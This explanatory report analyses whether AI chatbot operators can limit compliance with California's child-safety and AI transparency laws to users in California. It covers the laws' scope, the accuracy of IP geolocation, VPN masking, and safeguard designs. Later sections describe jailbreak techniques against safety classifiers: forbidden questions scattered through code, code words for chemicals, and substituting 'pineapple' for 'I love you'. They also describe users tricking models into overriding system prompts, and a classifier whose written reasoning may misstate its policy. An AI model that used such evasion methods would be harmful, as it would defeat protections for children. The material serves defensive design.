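An operator that allows children to use its chatbot must publish a child safety policy on its website. The policy must explain in general terms how the chatbot prevents harm to children, how the operator identifies them, and how it meets the rules on default settings, crises and advertising. If those protections run only in California, the operator needs to state that in the policy. Otherwise a parent in Ohio could read it, let her son use the chatbot, and later accuse the company of misleading her under Ohio's consumer protection law. Disclosing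 the limit would avoid that claim, but many companies would find it embarrassing to tell Ohio parents which protections their children don't get.

The operator must complete the risk assessment before making the chatbot available "to users in the state", so a company could release a new version in Texas while it finished the California assessment. The assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" with respect to child users, so it should examine the version that children in California will use, including its filters and settings.

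The operator must evaluate four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It has to describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and list any child safety experts it worked with on new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.

Evaluators testing whether a filter works will usually want to see how the chatbot behaves without it. Suppose they find that the underlying model encourages disordered eating in one conversation out of fifty, and that the California filter catches most of these replies. The company has complied in California, but it now also has written evidence of a danger to children in the other 49 states, where the filter is off, and a lawyer for an injured child in Ohio would want to see that evidence.

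Adam's Law also reduces the speed advantage of configuration. It defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. Unlike SB 53's definition of a frontier model, this definition doesn't depend on training. A new system prompt could therefore qualify if it changed the chatbot enough, and the company would have to assess the risks again before using the prompt in California. The law reduces this work by allowing one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots and by accepting assessments written for other laws if their scope and effect are substantially similar.

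Operators must also test, with representative samples, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, by January 1, 2028, and every two years afterwards. A company could test only its California interface. It also needs a public channel through which third parties can report incidents that involve a risk to children, and the law doesn't limit who may use it. A teacher in Oregon could file a report, and the company would find it hard to ignore a credible warning about its chatbot just because it came from outside California.

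An operator must get an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes a chatbot publicly available, whichever is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor reports on the operator's policies, its internal controls and the tests behind its safeguards. The operator must then send a summary to the Attorney General within 30 business days and post a shorter one online within 90 days. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including those of many smaller companion apps, are exempt from the audit until 2032 but must still do the risk assessment.

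Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors that CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as enacted on September 9. If AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027, as expected, the shorter version will apply. It omits the longer version's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, presumably because AB 1405 covers auditors separately. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says that AB 1405 and another new law, SB 813, put California alongside Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognised system for AI audits.

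An auditor can examine the California configuration alone, but the internal controls are usually company-wide. If the same engineers maintain the filters for every state and the same executive approves releases, the auditor has to examine their work, so the company gains little by presenting them as a separate California operation.

### Which users the laws protect

A California-only configuration relies on the assumption that an operator's duties cover only its users in California, but neither chatbot law states this outright. Each law defines an operator by reference to a user in the state, but most of the operator's duties concern "a user", "users" or "a child", with no mention of California. On a literal reading, a company with one user in Los Angeles would have to maintain a suicide protocol for its users in Ohio too. The risk assessment rule in Adam's Law does refer to "users in the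 state", so someone could argue that the omission of those words elsewhere in the law was deliberate.

The narrower reading is probably right. California courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should. The legislature also had an obvious reason to define operators by their users in California, since it wanted to protect those users. Still, the presumption helps a company in Texas more than one in San Francisco. An injured user from Ohio could argue that the San Francisco company's conduct took place in California because it made its decisions about safeguards there.

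The audit rule requires the first audit before a chatbot becomes "publicly available", but omits the words "in the state". A company that launched a new chatbot in Texas in 2030 and planned to bring it to California six months later could reasonably wait to commission the audit, though a cautious lawyer might advise against waiting.

### Training data and labels on AI content

Two other California laws are triggered by activity in the state but require things that a company can't easily provide in only one state. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data if they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not Californians pay for it (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must also document substantial modifications.

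AB 2013 requires the developer to post documentation of its training data on its website, where people in every state can read it. The information is the same for all users because they share the weights trained on that data. A separate version for California could add to the work. ETO's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines substantial modifications to include the results of retraining or fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tuned a model for Californian children might also have to document the data it used for that.

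xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law. In March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), a federal judge refused to block it because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company argued its appeal on November 18, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The law remains in force meanwhile, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies already working to comply.

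SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, governs labels on AI-generated images, video and audio. When it became operative on August 2, 2026, it applied to services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, which had to put a hidden label in the content and offer users a visible one (Morgan Lewis, 2026). SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, removed the one-million-user threshold and the visible-label requirement, but kept the requirements for a hidden label and a free tool to check it (text in CalMatters, 2026). The hidden label must identify the company and the AI system, and record when the system made or altered the content.

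The act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. To the extent technically feasible, the company must label "any" image, video or audio content that the system creates or alters, except where the changes are minor. Labelling only the images made by users in California would probably not satisfy that wording. It would also give Californians little protection, since most of the AI images they see online come from people elsewhere. The company could not easily limit the checking tool to California either, because the act requires the tool to be publicly accessible and allows restrictions only for security or to prevent misuse. Each day of violation carries a separate $5,000 penalty.

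| Law | Trigger | Position in December 2026 | Can compliance be confined to California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot platform to a user in the state | In force; duties for known minors end on January 1, 2027; annual reports begin on July 1, 2027 | Mostly |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Offering a companion chatbot to a user in the state | Age rule starts on January 1, 2027; most other duties on July 1, 2027 | Notices, settings and most filters, yes; assessments and audits, only in part |
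| AB 2013 | Making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians | In force since January 1, 2026; xAI's appeal is pending | No |
| SB 942, as amended by SB 1000 | Producing a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state | In force since August 2, 2026; amended on September 30 | Probably not |

Withdrawing from California would work better under these laws than under SB 53. A company that kept an image generator out of the state entirely would have no labelling duty for it. A company might instead offer a labelled generator in California and an unlabelled one elsewhere, both with the same weights. The act doesn't specify how different two products must be to count as separate systems, so a court might decide that the company had one system and had failed to label most of its output.

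SB 1000 also contains a clause that could complicate any California-only configuration. The clause bars a company from requiring users to provide personal information for access to its AI system, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the transparency act. The definition of a generative AI system includes text, so the clause seems to cover chatbots too. Read literally, it would stop a company from demanding a home address to find out who lives in California, and it is in tension with Adam's Law, which requires operators to determine users' ages. A court would probably interpret the two laws so that a company could obey both. But Adam's Law doesn't require operators to collect home addresses, so a company would face less legal risk if it estimated location from a network address, without asking the user for anything.

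## Telling whether a user is in California

A location check can try to determine where a user lives or where they are now. The two can differ for travelers, such as a Californian visiting Reno or a Nevadan visiting Los Angeles. A company has to decide which of them should get its California-only configuration before it can judge whether a network address or any other signal is good enough.

### Residence and presence

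SB 243 and Adam's Law both refer to "a user in the state", which suggests presence rather than residence. The legislature could have specified residence, as it did in the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, which gives rights to "consumers" and defines them as California residents. The text of Adam's Law on GovBuddy takes its definition of personal information from the section of that act that defines "consumer", but doesn't limit users to residents. AB 2013, the training data law, refers to "Californians", which sounds more like residents.

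Checking whether a user is in California takes more work than checking whether they live there. People rarely move to another state, so a company could ask for a home state once and keep the answer for years. But a user can enter California at any time, so a company that follows the statutes' wording exactly has to check again whenever they open the app. Those checks would give it a rough record of its users' movements, including those of the children the law is meant to protect.

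A cautious company could apply the safeguards to anyone who lives in California or appears to be there. That would cover the Nevadan in Los Angeles, as the law requires. It would also cover the Californian in Reno, which the law probably doesn't require, but the company wouldn't have to change a Californian child's time limits and memory settings on every trip out of the state.

### Network addresses

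Every request to a chatbot includes an IP address, which the company's servers use to send the reply. Internet providers hold these addresses in blocks and assign them to customers. Commercial databases list an estimated location for each block, so a company can look up a user's approximate location almost instantly.

Locating users by IP address requires no effort from them but gives them no say. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) summarises a December 2025 meeting of internet engineers. Some participants objected that the practice derives private information about people without their knowledge or consent. Others thought it was becoming less useful for legal compliance because it is inaccurate and easy to get around.

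MaxMind, a large vendor of geolocation databases, estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that its products identify the right country 99.8 percent of the time, but the right US state only about 80 percent of the time. States are harder to infer because internet providers usually serve a single country, but many serve several states. Vendors used to report much better results. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) cites one test that put state-level accuracy between 97.2 and 98.2 percent, though it warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate such figures. The growth of mobile internet since then may explain part of the difference.

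MaxMind's 80 percent is a national estimate, and accuracy is probably higher in California. An error of 80 kilometres can easily put a New England user in the wrong state, but Los Angeles is roughly 300 kilometres from Nevada. The risk is higher in a place like South Lake Tahoe, which borders a town in Nevada. There seems to be no public error rate for California alone, so a company would have to measure its own.

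Accuracy depends heavily on whether the connection is fixed-line or mobile. *GPS-Based Geolocation of Consumer IP Addresses* (Saxon and Feamster, 2021) compared database estimates with GPS positions from smartphones in and around New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. For fixed-line broadband, the best database had a median error of 2.6 to 4 kilometres, depending on the city. Estimates for mobile connections were poor. The free MaxMind database assigned 87 percent of T-Mobile location reports from the New York region to just two points, one in New York and one in Newark, New Jersey. It put most of the rest in Philadelphia, Providence, Boston or Washington.

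These errors occur because mobile carriers send traffic from many phones through shared gateways. The address shows the gateway's location, but the phone may be in another state. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* adds that a mobile address can pass between users hundreds of kilometres apart within a few minutes.

Paying for a better database doesn't seem to solve this. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four databases against known locations in 175 countries. Median errors were 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed lines and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks. The mobile measurements came mostly from schools in poorer countries, so they are a weak guide to the size of errors in California. But all four databases did about equally badly on mobile, and one database's paid version did no better there than its free version.

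The underlying data also contain mistakes. Network operators publish files that list the locations of their own addresses. *Geoflaw* (Gasser, 2026) found more than 5,000 of these files, covering 1.6 million address blocks, and between 12 and 20 percent of the links to them failed each week. Of the 281,000 blocks that appeared in more than one file, only about 3,800 had conflicting locations. Iyengar and colleagues report that some databases keep a block's old location for weeks or months after one operator sells it to another. When a database has no specific location for an address, it may return the centre of the country, which has put millions of addresses on a farm in Kansas. A company that took those coordinates literally would turn off the safeguards for any Californians using those addresses.

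Privacy relays also cause errors. Apple's iCloud Private Relay hides a subscriber's real IP address and substitutes one that Apple associates with the same general area. Apple publishes the approximate locations of these substitutes, and MaxMind's databases use those locations, according to its *Data updates for Apple iCloud Private Relay*. *Internet Localization of Multi-Party Relay Users* (Flynn, Bronzino and Schmitt, 2023) checked three databases against Apple's list. Two had median errors below 2 miles for older-style (IPv4) addresses in the United States, but a minority of errors were very large. Among addresses Apple had recently added, a quarter of MaxMind's estimates were more than 190 miles off.

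Flynn and colleagues measured only whether the databases agreed with Apple's list, because they couldn't see where the users were. Even a database that matched the list perfectly could place someone in the wrong state. BlazingCDN, a content delivery company, says in its blog post *iCloud Private Relay and CDN Delivery* (2026) that users can also choose a broader setting that reveals only their country and time zone. Someone in Los Angeles could then get an address that places them in Seattle, which is in the same time zone. The post says the relay carries Safari browsing and unencrypted app traffic, so it should affect a chatbot's website more than its iPhone app, which almost certainly encrypts its traffic.

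### Other signals

**Device location** comes from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. Phones in Saxon and Feamster's two samples reported median accuracies of 11 and 17 metres, so a working reading should give the wrong state only very close to the border. Users have to agree to share their location, which is the main difficulty. *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) quotes Apple's statement that apps get no data from Location Services when a user turns it off, though they may still use the network address. A company that relied on device location would need a fallback for everyone who refused.

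Device location also reveals far more than whether a child is in California, which is all the company needs to know. A series of precise readings can identify her home and school. The app could instead check on her phone whether she is in the state and send back only a yes or no. Inria's *New paper accepted at ACM HotNets 2025* describes a more ambitious proposal to let users prove their location to a service at a level of detail they choose. Under Adam's Law, an operator may use personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot where necessary to comply with the law, but it couldn't reuse the child's location to build an advertising profile.

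**A billing address** shows where the paying customer lived when they last updated their card details. If the company already collects it, users don't have to do anything extra. But users of a free service don't have one on file, and many teenagers use either a free account or a parent's subscription. A Berkeley student whose parents pay from Ohio would appear to be in Ohio all year.

**A phone number** is weaker evidence. The digits traditionally identified a country, then an area, then often a local exchange (Potaroo, 2025), but Internet Protocol Journal (2026) says the link between a fixed-line number and a place "used to be the case". Americans can keep a mobile number when they move, so a San Francisco area code may show only where someone bought their first phone. Asking for a number also adds a step to registration and ties the account more closely to a real identity.

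**An account declaration** is the user's own answer to a question about where they live or where they are now. It takes a few seconds and reveals little about the user. Adults with no reason to lie will probably answer correctly, though they may forget to update the answer when they travel. A thirteen-year-old who learns that choosing California means a one-hour limit has an obvious reason to choose another state.

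**An app-store region** is nearly useless for telling whether a user is in California, because Apple and Google assign accounts to countries rather than states. It can help rule out someone in France, and it requires nothing extra from the user. The age signal that Adam's Law tells operators to request contains an age bracket, so it doesn't identify the user's state either.

Most of these signals show, at best, where a user lives, but the chatbot laws depend on where the user is. The Californian in Reno should therefore be classified as outside California, and the Nevadan in Los Angeles as inside it.

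| Signal | Californian visiting Reno | Nevadan visiting Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Device location | Outside | In California |
| Network address on hotel Wi-Fi | Usually outside | Usually in California |
| Network address on a mobile network | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Billing address | In California | Outside |
| Phone number | Usually in California | Usually outside |
| Declared home state | In California | Outside |
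| App-store region | No answer | No answer |

### How betting companies check

States that license online betting generally require a bettor to be physically inside the state when placing a bet, wherever they live, so betting companies already need to know which state a customer is in. Iyengar and colleagues list betting rules among the common legal uses of network addresses, but note that companies often combine addresses with other signals.

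Betting apps typically do much more than look up an address. They require access to the device's location, check for software that disguises it, and repeat the check while the customer is playing. On a computer, the customer may have to install an extra program. If the app can't confirm the location, it blocks the bet.

A chatbot company could copy the location checks that betting companies use and would probably make far fewer mistakes, but users would find them intrusive. People who want to bet have a reason to put up with the checks, and the betting company already needs to know who they are. A student using a library computer to get help with an essay may be unable to install anything, and may reasonably object to a chatbot tracking her location.

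A chatbot company can also give the California safeguards to anyone whose location it can't confirm and let users who object share their device location, an option that doesn't work for betting. Nobody loses access, and the company needs precise location data only from people who want to avoid the safeguards. But some people in other states would have to give up privacy to get the ordinary product.

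### What the errors add up to

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in the United States, 12 million of them in California. Its location check misses 5 percent of the users in California and wrongly includes 2 percent of the rest.

- Californians left without the safeguard: 12 million × 0.05 = 600,000
- Outsiders placed under it: 88 million × 0.02 = 1.76 million

The second error rate is lower, but it applies to a much larger group. The company would apply the safeguard to 13.16 million people, about 13 percent of them outside California. The 5 percent miss rate may also be too low. If the check identified only 80 percent of Californians, in line with MaxMind's national estimate, it would miss 2.4 million.

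MaxMind sells some products that attach a confidence percentage to each state estimate. A company can use such a score to decide how sure it has to be before it applies the safeguard. A lower threshold catches more Californians and more outsiders. Again with invented numbers:

| Confidence required | Californians missed | Outsiders included |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15%, or 1.8 million | 0.5%, or 440,000 |
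| Medium | 5%, or 600,000 | 2%, or 1.76 million |
| Low | 1%, or 120,000 | 10%, or 8.8 million |

The right probability threshold for applying the safeguard depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a user is in California, *M* the harm from missing a Californian, and *W* the harm from wrongly including someone outside the state. Applying the safeguard is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*M* + *W*). If a company thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, it should apply the safeguard to anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of being in California.

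How much it matters if a safeguard reaches users outside California depends on the safeguard. A crisis referral does no obvious harm to a suicidal user in Arizona, but a one-hour limit is a real nuisance to an adult there. The company could impose that limit by mistake if it treats all its California users as children. If it determines users' ages instead, most of its location errors won't affect adults, and the out-of-state users under the limit will be children, some of whose parents may welcome it.

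A company's liability for failing to identify a California user depends partly on how courts treat honest mistakes. Adam's Law has no exemption for reasonable errors about location. But its civil penalties apply to negligent and intentional violations, so a company that carefully tested its location check could argue that it wasn't negligent when the check missed a child. That argument may be less useful against a family's lawsuit, because the section on private claims doesn't mention negligence.

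The formula works only if the confidence scores are accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. MaxMind also publishes an accuracy radius, the distance within which the true location probably lies. Saxon and Feamster found that the radius separated good estimates from bad ones fairly well in their data. Nabi and colleagues found that 51 percent of their observations fell outside it, though their sample was worldwide, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither study tested the state-level scores. A company could test them by asking a sample of users to share their device location, though the people who agreed might not be typical.

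Combining signals can reduce the number of misses. Suppose the company also asks users for their home state, and that this question alone would miss 10 percent of people in California and wrongly include 3 percent of people elsewhere. If the company applies the safeguard when either check indicates California, and the errors are independent, it misses 0.5 percent of people in California, or 60,000. It also wrongly includes about 4.9 percent of people elsewhere, or 4.3 million. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a teenager who disguises her network address is also likely to lie about her home state.

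### How many people mask their location

The best evidence on location masking comes from state laws that require pornography websites to verify visitors' ages. Since 2023, 25 states have adopted such laws, and Pornhub, the largest of these sites, has blocked access entirely in most of those states. People there can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

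Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 American internet users. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 had been on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there;
- about 30 continued on restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs;
- about 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws;
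- about 10 disappeared.

On the sites that did restrict access, 59 percent of the earlier viewing time continued. The researchers couldn't see VPN use directly, so they inferred it from visits that should have been impossible. They argue that other explanations account for little of that viewing time. The panel left out private browsing windows and mostly covered desktop computers. It included only adults, though those aged 18 to 24 seemed to use VPNs more than somewhat older people did.

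Search data show a similar pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Searches for the main complying site fell by 51 percent, and searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by 48.1 percent. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, estimated that VPN searches rose 47 percent in the week a law took effect and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. These percentages measure changes in search interest rather than numbers of users, so a large rise from a low base could still involve few people.

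There is less evidence about teenagers. *Four in five UK 16- and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography*, from City, University of London, reported that 46 percent of that age group surveyed in 2021 had used a VPN or the Tor browser, which also hides a user's address. The figure covers use for any reason, so it shows that many teenagers know how to use these tools, but not how many would use them to avoid a chatbot's safeguards.

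People would probably mask their location less often for chatbots than for Pornhub. Users in most of the affected states lost all access to Pornhub, while a California-only configuration would only restrict some of the chatbot's features. Many users wouldn't notice a crisis protocol or a filter, so they would have no reason to avoid it. But a child who talks to a companion for five hours a day would immediately notice a two-hour daily limit and have a reason to avoid it.

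That child is also one of the users the law most needs to reach. Ordinary database errors are mostly unrelated to how people use a chatbot, but masking is more common among those who most want to escape the restrictions. A check that misses 5 percent of Californians overall could therefore miss a much larger share of the heaviest users. Database vendors try to identify VPN addresses, and a company could apply the safeguards to those addresses by default. The safeguards would then also apply to office workers in Denver whose employer routes their traffic through a VPN.

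### When the developer can't see the user

All these signals require a direct connection between the company and the user, but many people use a model through another company's product. A start-up might build a companion app on a large developer's model and send each user's message from its own servers. The developer then sees the network address of a data centre in Virginia, even if the user is in San Diego. It has no account or billing address for her, and no access to her phone's location.

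Under Adam's Law, the start-up would normally be the operator. The law exempts companies that offer a chatbot only to their own workers, and colleges that offer one only for educational use, but it has no general exemption for businesses that rent a model from someone else. The start-up can check its users' locations, but it may control only some of the safeguards. It can set a timer and write a system prompt, but it can't retrain the developer's model and may not be able to adjust the developer's filters.

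The start-up can solve part of the problem by labelling each request with whether the user is in California and whether she is a child. The developer could then apply the right configuration without learning anything else about her. But it would have to trust the label, and a start-up that wanted fewer restrictions could label every user as an adult outside California. The developer could require accurate labels in its contract and investigate suspicious patterns, such as a popular app that appears to have no users in California. If the start-up's customers resell the service again, the developer has even less control.

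A developer could instead apply the safeguards to every request that arrives through another company's product. That would protect users in California without a location check, but it would also restrict the model for every customer in every state, including businesses whose products are unrelated to companionship.

When anyone can download a model's weights, a person can run the model on their own computer without sending any request to the developer. The developer then has no request to use to look up the user's location, and can't switch on a California setting later. It could block downloads from Californian IP addresses, but that checks only the downloader's location, and only once. Anyone outside the state can still pass on a copy.

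The developer could also write a geographic limit into its licence. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2, for example, gives people domiciled in the European Union no rights to the image-reading models. Such a clause may help the developer legally, but the model behaves the same way for someone who ignores it.

A company that builds a companion chatbot on downloaded weights and offers it to the public becomes the operator and can check its users' locations in the usual ways. But if a teenager in Fresno runs the model herself, she may be the only operator. Her only safeguards are then the ones the developer trained into the weights, which are the same for everyone.

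## Changing behaviour for some users while the weights stay the same

A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every message before it reaches the model and every reply before it reaches the user. This gives the company several chances to apply a rule to only some users.

### One message from Fresno

Suppose that in August 2027 a fifteen-year-old in Fresno tells a companion chatbot that nobody else understands her, and asks whether it loves her. Her app sends the message to the company's servers with her account details and network address. Software there estimates her state and age bracket, then uses both to look up the rules for her. In simplified code:

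```
function choose_rules(location, age, product):

    if location is unknown:
        region = "California"      # default to the stricter rules
    else if location.chance_of_california >= 0.10:
        region = "California"
    else:
        region = "elsewhere"

    if age is unknown:
        age = "13 to 15"           # youngest group the product admits

    return RULES[region, age, product]
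```

As before, the 10 percent threshold assumes that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful inclusion. The default for an unknown location resembles one that OpenAI announced for age in ChatGPT. If the company isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the under-18 experience and lets adults verify their age.

The lookup takes almost no time and returns several settings. Ordinary software applies some of them before calling the model. The girl has used 40 minutes of her one-hour limit, so the conversation can continue. Memory is off by default for fifteen-year-olds, so the server doesn't fetch anything from her earlier chats.

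The server then assembles the system prompt from the company's general instructions, followed by a paragraph for children in California. The added paragraph instructs the model to be kind but not to express or act out romantic feelings. An input classifier checks her message and the recent conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it found any, the server would add a crisis referral.

As the model writes a reply, an output classifier checks the text against the California policy. If the reply opens with a declaration of love, the classifier stops it, and the server either requests another reply or shows a prepared message.

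Finally, the server logs the rule set it chose, the version of each component and the classifiers' scores. If the girl's mother complains about a reply, staff can use that record to work out whether the location was wrong, the instruction was missing or a classifier made a mistake.

The server repeats all this for her next message, but a mobile network address may point to Fresno one minute and Las Vegas the next. If the rules changed each time, the chatbot would seem to change personality mid-conversation, so the company should keep the stricter rules until the session ends.

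### Instructions in the system prompt

An instruction in the system prompt takes less computation and staff time than the other controls. A paragraph adds a few hundred words to the model's input, and when many conversations start with the same text, the server can reuse the computation for it. Staff can rewrite the instruction in minutes. It works well for behaviour the model readily produces when asked, like using simpler language or giving the right hotline number, but the model can still fail to follow it.

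Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, tested how well models follow safety rules supplied this way. In their approach, CoSA, each customer's rules go into the system prompt as a plain-language "safety config". One example, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks.

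Simply giving a model the config didn't work very well. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave helpful answers within the rules to 23.7 percent of test prompts, and helpful answers that broke them to 2.0 percent. Most of its other answers were refusals or unhelpful. After training on 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers under many different configs, the model gave helpful answers within the rules to 52.0 percent of prompts, but helpful answers that broke the rules also rose, to 5.2 percent. When the configs involved kinds of risk left out of the training, the figures were 42.8 and 8.0 percent.

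These percentages are a poor guide to how a 2026 chatbot would respond to a typical teenager, because the model was small and is now two years old, and many of the prompts came from collections of risky requests. The experiment does show that having the trained model filter its own answers, replacing unsafe ones with refusals, reduced rule-breaking answers from 5.2 to 3.0 percent. The filter also reduced helpful answers within the rules from 52.0 to 45.5 percent.

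The filter lowered the trained model's average score from 0.408 to 0.368 on the researchers' measure. They rate each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then make the score negative if the answer violates the config. A refusal scores zero. The penalty for a forbidden answer therefore equals the reward for an equally helpful permitted one. A company trying to keep a chatbot from flirting with children should penalize forbidden answers much more heavily, and would probably keep the filter.

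Users can also try to get a model to ignore its instructions. Developers train models to put the system prompt above the user's requests, with partial success. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes tests of two general-purpose open models, in which the system prompt forbade a certain phrase and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. The larger model avoided the phrase 91 percent of the time and the smaller one 79 percent. A teenager who asks the chatbot to play her boyfriend in a story is trying a milder form of this trick, and she may try it many times in one evening.

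CoSA proposes that only authorised customers write configs, that the provider review each config before it is used, and that end users never be able to change it. A California config needs the same protection, because a user who could edit the system prompt could delete the California paragraph.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy usually means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead take a written policy and the text to check, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

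This design suits rules that vary by state. The company can write one policy for California and another for Washington, give both to the same classifier, and revise either when the state amends its law. It could start from the ready-made teen safety policies announced in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which are written as prompts for this kind of classifier, and add California's terms.

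Accuracy is less impressive when several policies apply at once. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger model got every label right for 46.3 percent of the texts, and the company's unreleased version did so for 52.2 percent. The test is strict because a text with one wrong label counts as a failure. If there were five policies and errors were independent, for instance, a score of 46.3 percent would mean the classifier was right about each policy roughly 86 percent of the time. Still, these results are a good reason to give the classifier only the rules for the user's own state. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform one that reasons from the policy.

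The reasoning takes time. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at an average of 13.3 seconds per text on a single graphics processor, while the fastest traditional classifiers took 0.02 to 0.11 seconds. A company with newer hardware and better-tuned software could cut that time considerably, but few teenagers would wait even three seconds for each check.

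To shorten the wait, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select conversations that need closer review, and sometimes has the reasoning model review a reply after the user has received it. This late review may be enough for a pattern that builds up over an evening, such as growing emotional dependence. It is much less useful when the chatbot makes a single declaration of love, because the child will have already read it.

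Safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches. If a company whose users were 12 percent Californian ran it only for them, the share would be closer to 2 percent. A company that finds it too expensive to run for everyone could therefore save a lot by limiting it to California.

OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. An auditor should therefore test the verdicts rather than trust the reasoning, even though it seems to explain each decision.

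### Classifiers trained for one kind of harm

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-tested example of a classifier trained for a single danger. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and the classifier learns from those examples. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system refused an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of real conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

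In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three successors that also guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first attacked an older design, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to put it back together. Others told the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless on its own.

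The team's solution was an "exchange" classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. Children's chatbots need this too. If a girl asks her chatbot to say "pineapple" instead of "I love you", a filter that checks only the reply will let "pineapple" through.

Reading everything with a larger classifier raised the cost by half, so the researchers added a cheap first stage. In the final version, this is a linear probe, a small formula that takes the numbers the model has already computed while writing and turns them into an estimate of harm. If *ψ* is the list of those internal numbers, the probe calculates

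*p* = σ(*w* · *ψ* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* come from training and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over recent words, so one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and for those conversations the system combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
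|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Of about 198,000 attempts against the final design, made over an estimated 1,736 hours, one succeeded. Against the exchange classifier, two of 226,000 did. Those counts are too small to rank the last three designs by safety, but the designs clearly differ in how much computing they use. If the older design used about as much computing as the one in the 2025 paper, the final design adds less than 1 percent to the model's computing. It also adds little delay, because it runs while the model is writing.

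The refusal figure comes from a month in which the system monitored real traffic without blocking any requests. It would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

A company can vary how strict such a classifier is by place without retraining it. The classifier gives each reply a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block a reply. It might block at 0.9 for adults everywhere and at 0.6 for children in California. The stricter setting would block more forbidden replies, but also more harmless ones.

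Romance and flattery will be harder to filter than weapons content. Ordinary conversations rarely involve nerve agents, but a child's chats with a companion chatbot are full of affection and praise, most of it harmless. A classifier for "excessive" flattery would probably either cause wrongful refusals at a rate far above one in 2,000 or miss much of the flattery it was built to catch. Each such rule also needs its own training data, so this method suits the few rules that stay stable for years.

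### A separate model or a small add-on

A company can also route Californian children's chats to a different model, such as one trained to be less flirtatious and less likely to try to become a child's closest friend. That training changes the model's whole manner, whereas a system prompt only gives instructions that the model may not follow, and a filter only deletes sentences after the model has written them.

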